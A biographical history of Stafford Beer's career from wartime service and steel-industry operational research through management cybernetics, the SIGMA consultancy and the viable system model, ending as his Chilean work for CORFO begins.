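# Stafford Beer: a career from operational research in steel to management cybernetics

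## Army service and operational research in steel, 1926–1961

Stafford Beer (1926–2002) was a British operational researcher who founded management cybernetics, the study of how firms, public services and governments regulate themselves. He served in the army from 1944 to 1949. Rosenhead (2006), in *IFORS' Operational Research hall of fame Stafford Beer*, lists his civilian posts: production controller and head of the operational research group at the steelmaker Samuel Fox (1949–1956); head of operational research and cybernetics at Fox's parent company, United Steel (1956–1961); managing director of the consultancy SIGMA (1961–1966); development director of the International Publishing Corporation (1966–1970); and consultant from 1970 until his death. His best-known consulting job, from 1971 to 1973, was Project Cybersyn, a system for steering nationalised industry in Chile.

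Operational research (OR) uses measurement and mathematical models to improve decisions about operations. It began in the British armed forces around the Second World War, at first in connection with radar. In *The Cybernetic Brain*, Pickering (2010) gives the typical problem of choosing a search pattern for a given number of aircraft, flying at a given speed, to find U-boats. Commanders had made such choices from experience, and the researchers tried to calculate the answer.

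Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and organisations. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named it. One central idea is feedback, the use of an action's results to correct the next action, as when a thermostat cuts the heating because the room has become warm. Another is variety, the number of distinct states a system can be in, which serves as a measure of its complexity. Ten on-off switches have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states. A hundred machines, each running, idle or under repair, have 3¹⁰⁰, a number with 48 digits. In *Brain of the Firm* (1972), Beer called this sort of complexity the fundamental problem of management. He wrote that managers think their problems concern men, materials, machinery and money, when the interaction among these causes the difficulty.

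### From philosophy to army psychology

Beer's father was chief statistician at Lloyd's Register of Shipping in London. At Whitgift School, Beer resisted specialisation and wanted to study philosophy, which the school did not teach. INFORMS, the American professional society for operational research, reports that he got himself expelled. In *Stafford Beer*, the obituary in the British OR journal, Rosenhead (2003) says more gently that his search for knowledge was too self-willed for the sixth form to contain.

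At 17 Beer started a degree in philosophy and psychology at University College London, which had moved to Aberystwyth in Wales for the war. In his one year there, 1943–44, he took a first in his first-year examinations and became English universities' backstroke champion, then left for the army. He never went back, and held no earned degree until 2000, when the University of Sunderland gave him a higher doctorate for his published work.

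Beer joined the Royal Artillery as a gunner in 1944. From 1945 he commanded a company of the Ninth Gurkha Rifles in India, then did intelligence work in the Punjab as a staff captain. He came home in 1947 and stayed in the army as a psychologist working on personnel questions, although he had no degree. According to INFORMS, he had tired of marching troops about in peacetime and persuaded the army to set up an education centre, where he was commanding officer and did research on psychopathology and illiteracy. He left in 1949 with the rank of captain.

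Beer took no part in wartime operational research (OR). By his own account, which Pickering relates, he came to something like it by chance when he tried to use symbolic logic, which he had studied during his year at University College, to organise large numbers of men into functioning systems. Allenna Leonard, his partner in later life, writes in Metaphorum's *Stafford Beer* (2017) that in India he used mathematics and statistics to predict what local leaders would do. He heard of OR as a field only after his return, and then concluded that he had been practising it unknowingly as an intelligence officer and as a psychologist. He made this judgement in hindsight, and the evidence for it comes from him and people close to him. It is more plausible than it sounds because, as Rosenhead remarks, OR had a wider remit in the post-war years than it has today.

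### Production control at Samuel Fox

Beer hoped to take a doctorate in psychology, but University College told him he would have to start again as a first-year undergraduate. In 1949 he went into steel instead, on a two-year management apprenticeship with the United Steel Companies. He worked for its subsidiary Samuel Fox for seven years, then moved up in 1956 to run a department for the whole company. Short accounts of his life often wrongly give 1956 as the year he joined United Steel.

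At Fox he soon gained the attention of the general manager, Sidney Howes, who appointed him to the new post of production controller. Beer then persuaded Howes to let him set up an OR group. The dates suggest that it was not the first in Britain outside the armed forces, although Pickering thinks it probably was. Hollocks (2017), in *A History of Simulation Development in the United Kingdom*, records that the steel industry's joint research body, the British Iron and Steel Research Association (BISRA), hired its first OR employee in 1945, and that the National Coal Board started OR in about 1948, under the name Field Investigation Group.

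A production controller has to say what each machine will make and when, and so when a customer's order will be ready. The works that Beer (1955), in *The Productivity Index in Active Service*, had in view turned out a large number of varied and changing products, and this makes the obvious measure, tons per week, nearly useless. A week of small, awkward orders yields fewer tons than a week of easy ones, however well everybody works. A ratio of times avoids the trouble, because it has no units and so allows comparison between unlike jobs. The simplest version is:

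productivity index = expected time ÷ actual time

An invented example shows the principle, though Beer's own index may have been more elaborate. Planners expect a job to take 10 hours, and it takes 12.5, so the index is 10 ÷ 12.5 = 0.8. The next job of the same kind is estimated at 20 hours. The planners divide this by the index to get 20 ÷ 0.8 = 25 hours, which they use for planning and quote to the customer. If the job then takes 22 hours, its index is 20 ÷ 22, or about 0.91, and the planners can raise the index they use. This is feedback in the ordinary sense, because the result of one job corrects the forecast for the next.

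One late job proves little, since any job can run late by chance. Statisticians therefore use a control chart, a graph of one measurement over time with limits drawn on it. A point inside the limits is probably ordinary fluctuation, and a point outside them is worth investigating. A works with many machines and products needs many charts, each with its own scale, and nobody can watch them all. *A Technique for Standardising Massed Batteries of Control Charts* (Beer, 1953) presented a simple apparatus and a method of standardising the charts so that a large number could be watched at once, and described its use in factory production control. The textbook way to standardise is to subtract the process's average from each reading and divide by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. A reading of +2 on any chart is then two standard deviations above average, a value that chance alone exceeds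 about once in 44 readings if the fluctuations follow the normal bell curve.

These papers covered how to sample productivity and how to routinely collect, assemble and present the figures. Pickering describes the aim as forecasting how long any given operation would take. He dates the two papers on the subject to 1953 and 1954, but the productivity paper came out in March 1955, and the paper that Grogan (2022) lists under 1954 in *Stafford Beer Bibliography to January 1994* is about OR and accounting. Beer returned to indices of this type in Chile nearly twenty years later.

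At Fox, Beer already wanted to go beyond single operations. In a closing passage that Pickering quotes, he looked forward to models of a whole integrated steelworks and suggested that these, together with advances in cybernetics, might lead to "a fully mechanized form of control". The mathematical tools he mentioned included linear programming, which finds the best mix of activities when each uses up limited resources in fixed proportions. He also wrote a report on linear programming for the British Institute of Management in 1955.

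Wire drawing, which thins metal by pulling it through dies, is a convenient example, again with invented figures. A ton of fine wire needs 4 hours of drawing and 1 hour of annealing (softening by heat) and earns £12. A ton of coarse wire needs 2 hours of drawing and 1 of annealing and earns £8. The shop has 80 hours of drawing and 30 hours of annealing available. If it makes only fine wire, drawing time runs out at 20 tons, which earn £240. If it makes only coarse wire, annealing time runs out at 30 tons, which also earn £240. The best plan, 10 tons of fine and 20 of coarse, uses every hour of both processes and earns £280. One can find this plan on graph paper because there are only two products, but one needs the method for fifty products and a dozen processes.

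### Tiddlywinks and ball bearings

Linear programming in this form treats every figure as fixed, but the figures in a steelworks vary. Suppose that ingots reach a rolling mill every 10 minutes and the mill takes 9 minutes to roll each one. If these times are perfectly regular, no ingot waits. If both times vary randomly around those averages, in the way elementary queueing theory assumes, the mill is busy 0.9 of the time and the average number of ingots waiting is 0.9² ÷ (1 − 0.9), or about eight. Hot ingots also cool while they wait, so the queue wastes fuel as well as time.

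That formula holds for one queue in front of one machine. Where furnaces, cranes and mills hold one another up, the practical method is to simulate the works by drawing times at random, moving the batches accordingly and counting the delays. Beer did this at first by hand, using tiddlywinks, the small counters from the children's game, to represent the flow through a steelworks. A hand simulation can be started the same afternoon, but Hollocks, who worked in the field for some thirty years, remembers that it was slow, that people made mistakes in applying the rules, and that one run was never enough because the purpose was to experiment. For a simulation of an iron-ore port that a journal reported in 1961, Centre for Computing History's *Feasibility and Financial Studies of a Port Installation* puts the time needed to simulate one year of operation at two weeks by hand, against two hours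 on a computer.

Beer's next device was the Stochastic Analogue Machine, which used ball bearings. "Stochastic" means subject to chance, and an analogue machine represents quantities by physical objects or movements instead of digits. Beer presented the machine in September 1957 at the first international conference on OR, in Oxford. Vahrenkamp (2026), in *The First International Conference on Operations Research in Oxford 1957*, summarises part of his case for it. Managers had reservations about results from digital computers and mathematical models and insisted on their own experience, so Beer wanted to let them watch chance at work in steel production. Vahrenkamp notes that Beer offered no evidence for this view of managers. It is plausible, however, and later work at United Steel took a similar approach, using displays and games.

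It is doubtful that anyone used the machine much. Hollocks describes a mechanical "analogue randomizer", evidently this machine or a similar one, which Beer designed at Samuel Fox to study complex queues. Fox built ten, but Hollocks saw only the remains of one and found no record or anecdote of their use. INFORMS overstates the machine's novelty in crediting Beer with one of the first special-purpose analogue computers, since by 1952 several institutions, including the Post Office Research Station in London, had built special devices to represent random queues, such as those in telephone traffic. Beer's machine did reach a wider public, since Grogan lists an entry by him, "SAM", in the catalogue of *Cybernetic Serendipity*, a 1968 exhibition at the Institute of Contemporary Arts.

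### Cybor House

With Howes's backing, the Fox group took on work for other parts of United Steel, and in 1956 Beer persuaded the company's board to set up a central Department of Operational Research and Cybernetics. The next year it acquired a large detached house in a Sheffield suburb, which Beer named Cybor House, from "cybernetics" and "operational research". In 1958 the department took over the house next door.

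Beer recruited from zoology, biology, English and economics as well as mathematics and statistics. This was unusual in industry and especially so in steel, where most managers had no degree. Jonathan Rosenhead, who wrote Beer's obituary, started work there two days after Beer left. In a 2021 interview for The Santiago Boys, he said the senior men had spent their lives working their way up the hierarchy, and he called the department an "alien outgrowth" full of young and unconventional staff. Those who had worked under Beer were completely divided over whether he was a genius or a charlatan.

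Despite the department's name, cybernetics had little place in its day-to-day work, according to both John Ludley, an engineer who joined in 1960, and Hollocks, who came in the mid-1960s. Ludley recalls in The Santiago Boys' *John Ludley* that he worked on linear programming, critical path analysis (finding the chain of tasks that fixes a project's finishing date) and software to calculate stresses in steel structures for colleagues at Scunthorpe. Alongside this work, Beer ran his own experiments towards a cybernetic factory, one that would adapt by itself to its market.

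In his curriculum vitae, Beer called the department the world's largest civil OR group. Rosenhead, in his obituary of Beer, puts its professional staff at 70 or more, a number consistent with Pickering's, and writes that only the Coal Board's group came near it in Britain. He adds that the United Steel group was the larger of the two "according to Stafford, on appropriate definitions". It was therefore one of the two largest in Britain, but the claim that it was the largest rests on Beer's word and on how one counts. Testing his claim about the world would also require figures for American groups.

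The other claim of priority concerns a Ferranti Pegasus, which Beer's curriculum vitae says arrived in 1956 and was probably the first computer in the world used only for management science. The obituary gives the same year but says only that it was one of the first in Britain devoted to management. Science Museum Group's *Pegasus Mark I computer* describes the Pegasus as a valve machine that kept its data in nickel delay lines and on a magnetic drum. Ferranti sold about forty.

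The 1956 date is almost certainly wrong. Our Computer Heritage's *Ferranti Pegasus, Perseus and Sirius Delivery Lists and Applications* (2019) records only three Pegasus deliveries that year, one to Ferranti's own computing service and two to aircraft makers. It dates United Steel's delivery to January 1958, and Hollocks also gives 1958. BISRA had received a Pegasus in London two months earlier, also for operational research. The word "only" is doubtful too, because United Steel shared its machine with Sheffield University. If management includes clerical work, the catering firm J. Lyons was earlier still, having run a business computer, the LEO I, since 1951. United Steel is, however, the first manufacturing company on Ferranti's list whose Pegasus has operational research as its only application.

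### Tocher and computer simulation

The department's most lasting technical work came from Keith Tocher, a specialist in computing and statistics whom Beer hired from Imperial College, London, in about 1957. Tocher had told a meeting of OR practitioners in 1952 that the new electronic computers could solve all queueing problems by random simulation, though he regarded the method as "a stop-gap procedure". At United Steel he had to build a computer model of one of the company's steel plants. Some plants had open-hearth furnaces and others had electric-arc furnaces, but he saw that one standard model could represent any of them if the user changed the parameters. As he generalised the model to cover different layouts and operating rules, it stopped being specific to steel. He called the result the General Simulation Program.

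The program treats a works as a set of machines, each in some state, which change state at definite moments called events. It repeatedly moves the clock forward to the next moment when a machine finishes its task, releases every machine that finishes then, and starts each waiting task for which all the necessary machines are free. Suppose a furnace is ready to empty at 10.40 but the only crane is busy until 10.50. The program starts the emptying at 10.50 and records a ten-minute delay. To learn whether a second crane is worth its price, the user simulates some months of production with one crane and then with two, and compares the output.

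Tocher conceived the scheme in 1957 and published it with D. G. Owen in 1960. Hollocks regards it as the first identifiable specialist package for simulation, and a handbook for it survives in NC State University Libraries' *United Steel Companies Department of Operational Research and Cybernetics Handbooks, 1959-1960*. Tucker, in *Computing and Innovations in Steelmaking*, describes another steelworks simulation, a model of the Port Talbot works that Ray Neate and John Dacey of the Steel Company of Wales reported in 1958. It took two man-years to design and code for a Pegasus in London. Unlike Tocher's program, which was a tool for making models, it represented steelmaking at one company. Tocher wrote his program in machine code for a single Pegasus with home-made modifications, so other firms could borrow its ideas but could not run it.

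Tocher's team also had to make the results clear to managers. For one early study of a melting shop, they built a display board about six feet by three and updated it from the computer's output as the simulated hours passed. Rosenhead remembers that by 1961 or 1962 works managers were coming in to play the simulation as a game. The computer made the routine decisions, while the managers made the others and saw what followed. He adds that such a model was only as good as its data and left out much of what goes on in a real works.

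Beer persuaded a sceptical company to provide the money and buildings, and he hired Tocher, but he should not be credited with the program itself. Ludley says that Tocher kept his distance from Beer's cybernetic projects, which Tocher thought highfalutin. Rosenhead judged that few of Beer's own innovations lasted at United Steel once he was no longer there to argue for them. Simulation would have come to industry anyway, though it came early to United Steel.

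Beer left in 1961, at 34, to launch SIGMA. The department then strengthened its focus on OR. By 1964 Tocher led a staff of 80 to 90, and soon afterwards a transistor computer arrived and the Pegasus was scrapped.

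## Management cybernetics and the SIGMA consultancy, 1950–1966

Beer read Wiener's *Cybernetics* in 1950, early in his time at Samuel Fox. He recalled in 1994 that his reaction was "My God, I'm a cybernetician!", and Rosenhead writes in the obituary *Stafford Beer* that Beer sent Wiener a letter saying much the same. According to Web of Wealth (2015), Beer also contacted Ross Ashby, the English psychiatrist whose ideas he came to use most, and attended the first International Congress on Cybernetics at Namur, Belgium.

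Beer did not meet Wiener until 25 May 1960, on his first trip to the United States. In a diary of the visit, which Pickering quotes in *The Cybernetic Brain*, Beer wrote that Wiener "almost vaulted over his desk to embrace me" and thanked him for the lectures, the writings and Cybor House, which had helped his reputation in Europe. Beer is the only source for this scene, though Rosenhead reports that Wiener later identified him as the father of management cybernetics.

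### Systems that nobody can fully describe

Beer never gave up operational research, but he came to think it suited only part of what a manager deals with. In his first book, *Cybernetics and Management* (1959), he sorted systems by how complex they are and by whether chance affects them. In a deterministic system the present state fixes the next one, while in a probabilistic system the present state only makes some next states more likely than others.

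| | Deterministic | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | window catch, billiards, machine-shop layout | penny tossing, jellyfish movements, statistical quality control |
| Complex | digital computers, planetary systems, automation | stockholding, conditioned reflexes, industrial profitability |
| Exceedingly complex | none | the economy, the brain, the company |

Beer granted that the classes have no sharp boundaries. Physics deals with billiard balls, statistics with pennies, and operational research with stocks and profitability, because people can in principle know and predict these things. He assigned the economy, the brain and the company to cybernetics. He did not expect anyone ever to describe an economy or a brain fully. A company, he wrote, is not alive but has to behave very much like a living organism, since it must learn from experience and adapt to changing surroundings to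 survive.

Beer's argument against OR is weaker than it looks if it rests only on models being incomplete, because every useful model leaves something out, including Tocher's steelworks simulations. His argument is stronger where the set of relevant factors changes. For example, a model of steel demand based on last year's customers and products does not include a rival material that comes on the market next year.

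### Ashby's law and the homeostat

Ashby's law of requisite variety states that a regulator needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it must counter. A simple version uses three numbers: D, the number of different disturbances; R, the number of responses available to the regulator; and O, the number of different outcomes that still occur. If two different disturbances always lead to different outcomes when they meet the same response, then:

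O ≥ D ÷ R

Suppose a rolling mill can suffer 12 kinds of trouble and its manager has 3 standard responses. Each response can turn at most one kind of trouble into any given outcome, so at most 3 kinds of trouble can end in the same result, and the manager faces at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 different results. To get the same good result every time, the manager needs 12 responses or a way to reduce the troubles, such as a stock of ingots that makes late deliveries harmless. The law sets only a minimum, because 12 responses don't help if they are the wrong ones. Under this law, a head office with a short rule book cannot regulate a works with thousands of possible troubles, however clever its staff are.

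In 1948 Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that found suitable responses by itself. He made it from Royal Air Force bomb control units (Hancock, 2024, *Spontaneity and Control*). It had four units, each with a moving needle, and each unit fed electric current to the others. While a needle stayed near the middle, its unit kept its settings. If the needle strayed too far, a relay tripped and a rotary switch moved to another position, which changed the unit's response to the incoming currents. The switch kept stepping until the needle settled. Each switch had 25 positions, so the machine had 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations to try, and nobody had specified in advance which ones were stable.

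If one such unit drives another out of its limits, the second changes its settings, which may upset the first. Pickering describes this as mutual vetoing. It stops only when both units are within their limits at the same time. Beer thought a firm and its market should reach a balance in the same way.

### The cybernetic factory

Beer set out his design in "Towards the Cybernetic Factory", a talk he gave in June 1960 at a symposium on self-organisation at the University of Illinois and published in 1962. He began with the automatic factory, then a fashionable idea in the United States, in which machines would control other machines and move materials without any workers present. Beer objected that it was not automatic enough. He compared it to a "spinal dog", a dog with its nervous system surgically cut off from the higher parts of its brain. Beer argued that such a factory has reflexes but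 cannot survive a radical change in its market, because the few managers left at the top have to serve as its brain and are only occasionally in touch with the rest of it.

Beer wanted to give the factory an artificial brain with three parts:

- The T-machine senses. It takes in figures on orders, supplies, stocks, finance and performance, and finds patterns in them, much as a brain recognises an object from many separate sensations.
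- The U-machine adapts. It is a homeostat that keeps changing its own arrangement until the company and its environment are both in acceptable states.
- The V-machine acts. It works like a T-machine in reverse and turns the U-machine's general output into detailed instructions to buy, stock and produce.

Suppose orders for thin rod fall and unsold stock builds up. The T-machine registers the pattern. The U-machine, now outside its limits, moves to a new setting, which the V-machine converts into a different rolling schedule and smaller purchases of steel. Customers and suppliers react, the T-machine takes in the new figures, and the cycle repeats until the U-machine is back within its limits. Managers would no longer run production but would oversee a number of self-running businesses and decide which to encourage and which to close, a task Beer called "eugenics".

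The second half of the talk was a progress report from the Templeborough Rolling Mills, a division of United Steel that made steel rods. Beer's team sorted the data on the mill and its surroundings into 19 kinds, which he called "sensations", including tons bought and tons requested. The T-machine was eventually supposed to do this sorting, but at Templeborough the researchers did it themselves, using OR studies.

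They then combined the 19 kinds of data into 12 measures, six mainly about the company and six about its environment. All 12 depended on ratios of expected to actual behaviour, like the productivity index Beer had developed at Fox. He now argued more generally that no model of an exceedingly complex system can be adequate, but that feedback from its past errors can correct its next prediction. The correction accounts for everything the model leaves out, including factors nobody has thought of, and for errors in arithmetic. This works well as long as the unknown influences change slowly, but if they change suddenly, the correction will be out of date when the manager needs it.

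Staff measured the 12 values daily and plotted them on boards in an operations room. Beer called a chart of one year's readings an encephalogram, after the recordings of electrical activity in the brain, and thought its rhythms might be more informative than its levels. Pickering knows of no later work on this idea, by Beer or anyone else, and considers it a red herring.

From there on, the mill's managers stood in for the U-machine by looking at the record of past states, deciding what to do and giving the orders. Beer had simulated a cybernetic factory in the sense that his staff carried out, by hand and by calculation, the steps he intended for the T-machine. Nobody built a T-machine, a U-machine or a V-machine. The mill gained a useful daily set of indicators in a room where managers could see them, which was closer to OR than to an artificial brain. Pickering gives no figures on whether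 the mill ran better as a result.

Beer's case that he could build a V-machine was also weak. He argued that it was equivalent, in set theory, to a T-machine, so a solution for one was a solution for the other. But the T-machine discards detail, and the V-machine would have to restore it from 12 measures that no longer contained it. For example, a low index may come from a broken furnace or from poor ingots, which require different orders.

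Beer thought the U-machine was the key and had to come first. In 1960 he had no clear idea how to make it, and a blind search like a homeostat's takes too long. Suppose each of the 12 measures is within its limits half the time, independently of the others. A random setting then satisfies all of them about once in 2¹², or 4,096, tries. At one try a day, the search would take eleven years on average, and the market would change many times in that period. Human managers do better because they have some idea of which settings are worth trying.

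The talk nevertheless attracted some interest. Hancock found requests for the text from IBM, RCA and half a dozen other American companies. The economist Friedrich Hayek was in the audience, and Beer wrote in his diary that Hayek thought the approach a revelation compared with classical analysis. Hayek had argued since the 1930s that central planners cannot gather the knowledge scattered among buyers and sellers. Hancock thinks this argument doesn't apply to Beer's scheme, because the scheme replaces the planner with a device that nobody needs to understand.

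People still have to choose the input figures and decide which states count as acceptable. Beer had not yet defined the variable that the U-machine was to keep within limits. A doctor at the symposium noticed this gap and asked whether the brain, which aimed only at survival, wanted "to be evil or good".

### Water fleas, Euglena and a pond

Ashby had begun a larger successor to the homeostat, and Pickering thinks Beer must have known by the mid-1950s that the project was making little progress. Beer therefore looked for a U-machine in nature. Any living thing that adapts to its surroundings already does what a homeostat does, with far more variety than an engineer could build into a machine. Beer hoped to take something already lively and only constrain it, rather than assemble inert parts from a blueprint.

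Beer worked on this partly with Gordon Pask, another British cybernetician. In 1958, in Pask's London flat, they passed a current between electrodes in a solution of iron salts. Threads of iron grew, wavered and dissolved, and neighbouring threads gradually merged into structures that withstood disturbance. Hancock says they hung a microphone out of the window and played the traffic noise loudly beside the dish, and Pask wrote that they had "made an ear".

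Beer told the Illinois symposium that such a dish might be doing the equivalent of inverting a matrix of order 20,000, a huge calculation for the time, for perhaps ten cents. He admitted that the only trouble was that "you do not know what the answer is". He did not think this mattered, because a factory could use the answer without anyone reading it. But anyone checking his claim would need to read the answer, since it might be wrong or might not be an answer at all.

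Beer's own experiments mostly used small pond life. In the first series he mixed iron filings with dead leaves and fed them to *Daphnia*, freshwater crustaceans a few millimetres long, until they had swallowed enough iron to respond to magnets. He then tried to use electromagnets to represent changes in the environment and to read the colony's reaction as a change in the electrical properties of the tank. But the animals excreted the filings, and as these tiny magnets built up in the water, any organisation that had started to form collapsed.

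*Euglena*, single-celled organisms that react to light, needed no iron. Beer shone a point of light into a tank of them and used a photocell to measure how much light the colony absorbed. The cultures were hard to maintain, the cells tended to stop moving, and he failed to isolate a livelier strain. He also came to doubt that a colony of one species was ecologically stable.

A Dr Gilbert, who had been trying to improve the cultures, suggested using a whole pond. Beer filled a large tank with samples from ponds in Derbyshire and Surrey, which included *Daphnia*, hydras and a leech, and connected it to the outside with lights and photocells in the same way. In his 1962 progress note, his last report on the work, he wrote that he tinkered with it from time to time in the middle of the night.

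The pond was probably stable enough, but Beer never found a way to make its inhabitants respond usefully to a factory. A pond settles into states that suit its own organisms. For it to manage a steelworks, every bad state of the works would have to disturb the pond, and the pond would have to settle only in states that were good for the works. Lights and photocells carry signals between the two, but they don't create that match.

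The same note covers things he only imagined, such as machines made of mice, bees or termites. The one success it mentions involved young children, probably Beer's own. They learned to solve simultaneous equations from feedback alone, and he explained none of the mathematics to them.

### SIGMA

By then Beer was running a consultancy in London, Science in General Management Ltd (SIGMA), which opened in October 1961. Rosenhead calls it the first substantial OR consultancy in Britain, a more careful claim than Pickering's that it was the first.

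According to short accounts of his life, Beer founded or launched SIGMA and ran it with Roger Eddison, a fellow operational researcher who later became president of the Operational Research Society. SIGMA grew out of discussions between the French consultancy SEMA (Société d'Économie et de Mathématiques Appliquées) and a British firm, Martech Consultants, about setting up an OR company, according to a fuller account. Henry Novy, who ran Martech, was responsible for finding people to lead it. He invited several OR practitioners to Paris for interviews and chose Beer, who agreed to come only if Eddison came too.

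The two versions conflict less than they seem, because the one that credits Novy and SEMA appears to be based on Beer's own tribute to Eddison, published in 2000. SEMA and Martech started the company, and Beer, with Eddison as operations director, built it into a substantial business.

Beer recruited through handwritten advertisements, hired social scientists and gave staff sabbaticals. Gloria Gillott, a mathematician, replied to his *Observer* advertisement for senior operational research men by asking about junior posts for women. She recalls in The Santiago Boys' *Gloria Gillott* that Beer offered her a job within half an hour of meeting her. She remembers only one other woman on the scientific side. Staff from different projects met for coffee every morning, and Gillott edited a fortnightly newsletter on the work in progress.

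Beer's curriculum vitae lists work for six government departments, the Gas Council, British Rail, the Port of London Authority and the Geddes Committee, a government inquiry into shipbuilding. SIGMA also advised on education in Yugoslavia and tourism in Israel. The list is evidence that clients wanted SIGMA's services, but it does not report the results of the work.

Accounts of the firm say it specialised in cybernetic models of organisation and corporate planning, for which Beer was responsible. Gillott, his project assistant, does not remember anyone using the word "cybernetics". She worked with him on a confidential project for the Ministry of Defence, and he once explained to a roomful of staff a report he was writing in symbolic logic, which she believes was for the Ministry. Nobody there could follow it, including Gillott, who had taken symbolic logic as one of her special subjects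 at university. She connected the project with the ideas in his next book only in retrospect. The firm had a computer room, but she did her sums on a desk calculating machine. As at United Steel, Beer seems to have kept the cybernetics largely to himself while his staff did OR.

SIGMA also took Beer's work to Chile some years before he went there as a government adviser. According to *Beyond Project Cybersyn*, a summary of research on his career in Latin America, the firm worked for Chile's largest steel producer on what began as an ordinary project to improve industrial operations, and tried to expand into other countries in the region. Rosenhead describes the Chilean work as extensive.

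SIGMA had more than 50 professional staff by 1966, when Beer left. INFORMS attributes his departure to a conflict with the firm's co-owners. Gillott heard no reason at the time, and she and some colleagues assumed that he had been attracted by the International Publishing Corporation (IPC), a SIGMA client and then the world's largest publisher. Both explanations may be true. SIGMA merged with Martech and Proplan that same year into what became the Metra Consulting Group, so its ownership was in question.

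### *Decision and Control*

Beer wrote *Decision and Control* (1966) while running SIGMA. He dictated much of it to a secretary, and Gillott drew a diagram for one passage that he thought needed more substance. Beer argued, borrowing from the American philosopher Charles Peirce, that people often settle their beliefs by habit or authority, and that managers should use the methods of science instead. He wanted a team from several sciences to first ask what kind of system the manager faced and whether some science already understood a system that behaved in the same way. For example, a biologist may recognise that a company's stock problem involves a form of regulation also found in the body. Beer opposed picking a technique such as linear programming first and then looking for somewhere to apply it.

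At that stage the resemblance is only an analogy, which can mislead. Beer's remedy was to describe both systems in exact terms, usually mathematical, and check that one maps on to the other. In mathematics, a homomorphism is a mapping that may merge many elements into one but preserves the relations among them. For example, a model of a steelworks might merge six furnaces into a single "melting" stage. The merger is valid if a stoppage at any furnace has the same effect on the rolling mill. If one furnace supplies the mill directly and the others feed a stockpile, the merger removes a relation that matters, and the model will produce wrong results.

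In a 1965 *Nature* article, which Hancock quotes, Beer proposed using homomorphic models for control in government as well. The method gives the brain comparisons of 1960 a firmer basis than mere likeness. The cybernetic factory did not meet the method's standard, because Beer had never shown that a pond or a dish of iron threads preserved the relations that mattered in a rolling mill.

The Operations Research Society of America gave the book its Lanchester Prize for 1966. The society had offered the prize every year since 1954 for the best publication on OR in English, according to its notice *The 1975 Lanchester Prize*. Beer was apparently the second winner from Britain, after Alec Lee in 1959, to judge by an *Erratum* (1994) in the British OR society's journal.

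INFORMS, the society's successor, lists the author, book, publisher and year on its awards page, *Stafford Beer*, but does not explain why the book won. The citation for the following year, in INFORMS's *Charles S. Beightler*, praises a textbook on optimisation for meeting two of the "stated criteria". Both match items on the list of five that Walsh (1970) published in *The 1969 Lanchester Prize* as chairman of the prize committee: contribution to the state of the art, originality, new vistas of application, unification or simplification of existing theory, and clarity of exposition. The 1966 committee therefore probably used much the same list. Originality, new applications and exposition fit Beer's book best. Rosenhead, who knew the field from the inside, wrote that it charms readers with its style.

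## Computer networks for a publisher and for Chile, 1966–1973

Beer's job as development director at the publisher IPC was to find future business, mostly in computing and information systems. He worked through the New Enterprises division and a company called International Data Highways, whose SCAN service sent data to more than a hundred stockbroking offices. A "data highway" was a line that carried computer data to distant users. Such lines were an unusual product in the 1960s, when most computers processed batches of punched cards in one building.

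Beer thought most firms used computers badly. As *The Cybernetic Brain* relates, he complained in 1967 that companies had automated their existing procedures, which dated from the days of the quill pen. He wanted them to ask, "What should my enterprise be like, now that computers exist?" Automation could also do harm. Beer had found that foremen in neighbouring departments warned one another of trouble while having tea. No organisation chart showed this link, so nobody thought to build it into the computer system that replaced the foremen, and the warnings stopped.

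Beer also objected to using computers mainly for records, because managers can change the future but not the past. He took this objection too far, since a firm needs its records to pay wages and taxes, and the software he later commissioned in Chile detected problems by comparing each day's figures with earlier ones.

Outside the company, Beer argued for a national computing strategy and a national institute of cybernetics at Brunel University, but got neither. He left IPC in 1970 after what he called a boardroom disagreement about development policy. He may have been ready to leave, since he later wrote that by 1969 he had come to the end of the road there and saw no point in looking for another safe job with a pension.

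### The viable system model

By late 1971 Beer had finished the manuscript of *Brain of the Firm*, in which he set out the viable system model (VSM). He still wanted a firm that adapted to its market as an organism does, but he had given up looking for a pond or a machine to act as its brain. Human managers would do that work, and the model specified what information each of them needed. Beer took its five functions from the human nervous system. In a state textile enterprise with three mills, they might look like this:

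- System 1 is the mills, each of which makes its own daily decisions.
- System 2 stops the mills from upsetting one another, for example with a shared schedule for yarn that is in short supply.
- System 3 is the director of operations, who looks at all three mills together and divides money and materials among them.
- System 4 looks outwards and ahead, at new fibres or a likely shortage of imported cotton.
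- System 5 is the chief executive, who decides what the enterprise is for and where it is going.

Systems 3 and 4 must agree on any change of plan. If System 4 proposes a move to synthetic cloth, System 3 may reject it because one mill would have to close for six months. System 4 then proposes another plan, and this continues until both accept one. Beer took this idea from Ashby's homeostat, in which the units veto one another.

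The model also nests. Each mill has its own five functions, with the spinning and weaving rooms as its System 1. The whole enterprise is a single System 1 unit in the textile industry, which is itself a unit in the national economy. *Stafford Beer and the legacy of Cybersyn* (Leonard, 2015) reports that Herman Schwember, who worked on the Chilean project, counted eleven such levels in Chile. The arrangement follows from Ashby's law of requisite variety, which requires each level to deal with most of its own problems and pass up only the few it can't handle.

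Beer claimed that every organisation able to survive has these five functions. This is hard to test, because if a firm does well without a planning department, a defender of the model can say that somebody does System 4's work informally. The model is more useful as a checklist, because it helps people notice jobs that nobody is doing. Beer thought that System 4 was "a fiasco" in most firms, with its parts scattered among departments. He also thought that an experienced practitioner could often find a factory's main problems in a day or two.

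### An invitation from Santiago

Salvador Allende became president of Chile in November 1970, leading the left-wing Popular Unity coalition, and began to nationalize large companies. The historian Eden Medina has written the main independent account of Beer's work there. *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006) draws on Beer's papers and on interviews with him and his Chilean colleagues.

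By the end of 1971 the state had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 other companies. Fewer than a quarter of the firms expropriated in the first year had been on the government's own list, partly because workers sometimes seized their factories without waiting for it. The government sent in managers, known as interventors, and shared these posts equally among the coalition's parties, even if a party had few able candidates.

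Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer, held the third-highest post in CORFO, the state development corporation in charge of nationalisation. He knew Beer's books from his student days, when he had worked for SIGMA's team in Chile. On 13 July 1971 he wrote to Beer that he could now apply scientific ideas of management "on a national scale", and asked for advice. Beer replied that he would give up any of his contracts for a chance to take part. They met in August at Beer's London club, where they talked in a mixture of French, English and Latin because Flores had little English and Beer no Spanish. CORFO paid Beer 500 dollars a day.

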